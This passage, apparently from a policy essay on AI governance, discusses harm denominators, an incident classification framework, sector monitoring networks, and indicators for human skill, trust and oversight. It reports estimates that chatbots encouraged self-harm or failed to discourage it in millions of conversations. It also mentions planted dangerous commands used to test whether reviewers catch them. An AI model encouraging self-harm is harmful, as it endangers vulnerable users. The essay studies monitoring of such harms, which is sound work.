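Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that a count of harms can't be interpreted without a denominator, the number of opportunities for harm. Reports could double because systems fail more often, people use them more, or people have become better at noticing and reporting failures. American regulators can calculate crash rates for self-driving cars because they can get data on both crashes and miles driven. Nobody has a comparable figure for deepfakes, or even an agreed unit, which could be the number of fakes made, people who saw them, or situations in which one could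 do damage.

A hospital could measure the rate of harm from AI software per output, per decision a doctor makes with its help, or per patient visit during which it was running. One hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs, so the same harms could look rare per output but common per visit.

Harm can also accumulate while the rate of mistakes falls. Suppose the hospitals have enough staff to investigate and correct 250 mistakes a year. They can correct all 200 mistakes in the first year, but they leave 150 of the 400 in the second year uncorrected, even though a mistake is less likely on each scan. A hospital choosing software needs to know the rate per scan, but a regulator has to compare the number of mistakes with the number people can correct to find out whether damage is building up.

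### A framework for classifying AI incidents

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a method that accounts for the denominator. (Santoro advised the project behind the paper, so his article does not independently support the method.) An investigator first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate the harm and the exposure in two successive periods and compare how fast each has changed.

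| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence is too poor or a trend is flat, the result is "Unclassifiable".

Their main example is conversations in which Americans sought a chatbot's support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. There is no public count of these, so Mengesha and colleagues combined figures from OpenAI with data on chatbot use. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of them. For 2025, they estimated about 12 million conversations, of which about 4 million were harmful in this way. The share of harmful conversations therefore fell from 60% to 33%, which the framework classifies as Mitigating, even though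 their number rose by two-thirds.

Mengesha and colleagues warn that harm can be large and growing even when it is labelled Mitigating. The label is also uncertain, because they assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's. After allowing for rough errors in their estimates, they gave Mitigating a weight of 59%, Unclassifiable 32% and Escalating 10%. The AI Incident Database had only two fully matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, so it would have been little help in judging the scale of the harm.

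The framework can show that yearly harm is growing, but it doesn't track how much of a stock remains or how much people repair. In the earlier example where hospitals hand over the same number of reading rooms to software every year, radiologists' unaided skill runs out after about 51 years. If exposure also stayed the same, both trends would be flat, and the framework would return "Unclassifiable" every year until the skill was gone. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are too diffuse or private for people to report.

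### A network of monitors

Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies, each of which would monitor one sector and share its data with the others. She models it on how financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine this network with central oversight of the most advanced AI.

She considers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions, and replies that the complexity of her hypothesis is an advantage because it encourages more targeted monitoring. That is a good reason to want such monitoring, but it doesn't show that anyone can do it. She acknowledges that researchers still have to work out which signals would give early warning.

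Other industries show that the data collection, at least, is feasible. Wei and Heim describe how farm workers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories and most American state governments contribute information on harm from pesticides. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of aviation workers. Through Sentinel, organizations share useful results without handing over all their records.

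In a network for sharing data about AI, a medical board could contribute how well radiologists score without software, and a bank regulator could contribute how often bank staff catch AI's mistakes. If both groups were getting worse at catching errors from the same company's model, the board and the regulator would have a common cause to investigate. Sharing data between countries could matter even more, because a country losing its radiologists needs to know whether its neighbors still have any who could teach.

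### What to measure

Such a network could start with one indicator for each stock. The table lists proposed yearly measurements and the results that should cause alarm.

| Stock | Yearly measurement | Alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in recordings | How often people reject authentic recordings, before and after an independent body confirms them | Confirmation changes few minds, or only those of one political camp |
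| Human skill | How well professionals at each career stage work without AI | Newcomers do clearly worse than earlier newcomers did |
| Human oversight | How many planted errors reviewers catch, and how long staff need to restore the work by hand | Reviewers catch fewer errors each year, or restoring the work takes longer than the public can wait |

The experiments on trust described earlier used different people, clips and questions, so they can't show a trend. A national survey could show each participant one new clip every year. A government could afford to have about 3,800 people a year judge authentic clips, which is enough to detect a rise in rejections from 10% to 12%. Other participants should see fakes, because people who reject more fakes but no more authentic clips have become better at telling them apart.

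It would be a bad sign if people rejected authentic clips more often, but they might still believe a clip once a court or newsroom had checked it. If checking no longer convinced them, the means of repairing trust would be failing too.

Researchers have better data on skill, though for few professions. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies covered only 32 doctors in total. Staff in Britain's breast screening program have read sets of difficult test mammograms for more than thirty years, through a scheme called PERFORMS. Other professions could copy this scheme if they kept AI out of the test.

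Results should be separated by career stage because experienced staff's scores can hide a decline among newcomers. Suppose radiologists work for 40 years and find 80 of every 100 tumors on a test, but everyone who joins from now on finds only 60. After five years, the profession's average would have fallen by only 2.5 points, while the newcomers' average would have shown the 20-point drop in the first year.

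The clearest data on oversight come from the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted among its testers' permission requests. Airports have run similar tests for much longer, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In 2015, news reports revealed that undercover inspectors had carried mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests, and the government reassigned the acting head of the screening agency.

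Few organizations publish how long they would need to go back to working by hand. This measure is useful partly because an organization can estimate beforehand how long would be too long. If tenants can manage for two weeks without a benefit payment and the housing office needs three weeks to restart manual decisions, the office's recovery time is already too long.

### Limits and what they cost

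Nobody knows the threshold for lost trust or skill in advance, but regulators can still set a limit. They can choose how much loss to tolerate in total, as they do with radiation exposure. They can also limit the rate of loss, for instance by requiring a profession to train at least as many people who can work without AI as it loses.

The most direct limit is a cap on deployment. New York City stopped issuing most new licenses for ride-hailing cars in 2018, partly because of congestion, without having to prove that any one car or company had caused the traffic. A health ministry could similarly require that a fifth of colonoscopies be done without AI, but this would harm some patients. If software raises adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points in ordinary use, as it did in trials, a country that performs 100,000 colonoscopies a year would find adenomas in about 1,600 fewer patients than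 if it used AI in all of them.

Requiring unaided practice can be much less burdensome. A radiologist could read one scan in twenty alone, write down her findings, and only then look at the software's. Patients would still benefit from the software, and she would find out what she had missed. If this doubled the time she spent on those scans, her workload would rise by about 5%. Trainees would need far more unaided practice, so hospitals would have to accept slower work from them for several years.

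A protected manual fallback costs money even when nobody uses it. Sweden has required its largest banks to keep providing cash services since 2021, even though few people there pay in cash. The housing office handles 10,000 claims a month, or nearly 500 per working day. If each claim takes half an hour by hand, the office would need about 30 caseworkers to keep up. Several cities could save money by sharing a team, but not if they all relied on the same software, because they could all need the team at once.

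Different losses also call for different limits. Unaided practice and manual fallbacks would help preserve skill and oversight but would do little for trust in recordings. If each company capped the number of videos its software could generate, a forger could still use several companies' software or run a model on his own computer. Paying for more verification would probably do more for trust than trying to limit the number of fakes.

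### False alarms and gamed targets

Any warning system will sometimes be wrong. Suppose regulators monitor 100 professions, of which five are close to losing a skill for good. Their indicator flags four of those five, but also a tenth of the other 95. The regulators would get about 14 alarms, and about 10 would be false. Watching for slow recovery after a shock would produce false alarms too.

The first response to an alarm about declining skills should be modest and easy to reverse, such as having people practice more without AI and testing them again. Regulators could reserve caps on AI deployment for declines that the second tests confirm. They can't wait too long, though, because retraining is slow.

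People also cheat when a measurement threatens their income. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, an executive at a subcontractor told workers to cover their radiation badges with lead so that their recorded doses would stay under the limit. A hospital that feared a bad score could coach its radiologists on old test scans, and a manager could tell reviewers which week to expect the planted errors. Outside testers who use new material on unannounced dates would make this harder, but they would cost more than letting each organization test itself.

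Publishing results without penalties would give people less reason to cheat, but it would also put less pressure on a failing organization to improve. One compromise is to penalize organizations for skipping or rigging the test, but to require practice rather than a fine after a poor score. A hospital would still have some reason to hide its decline, because practice takes staff away from patients.
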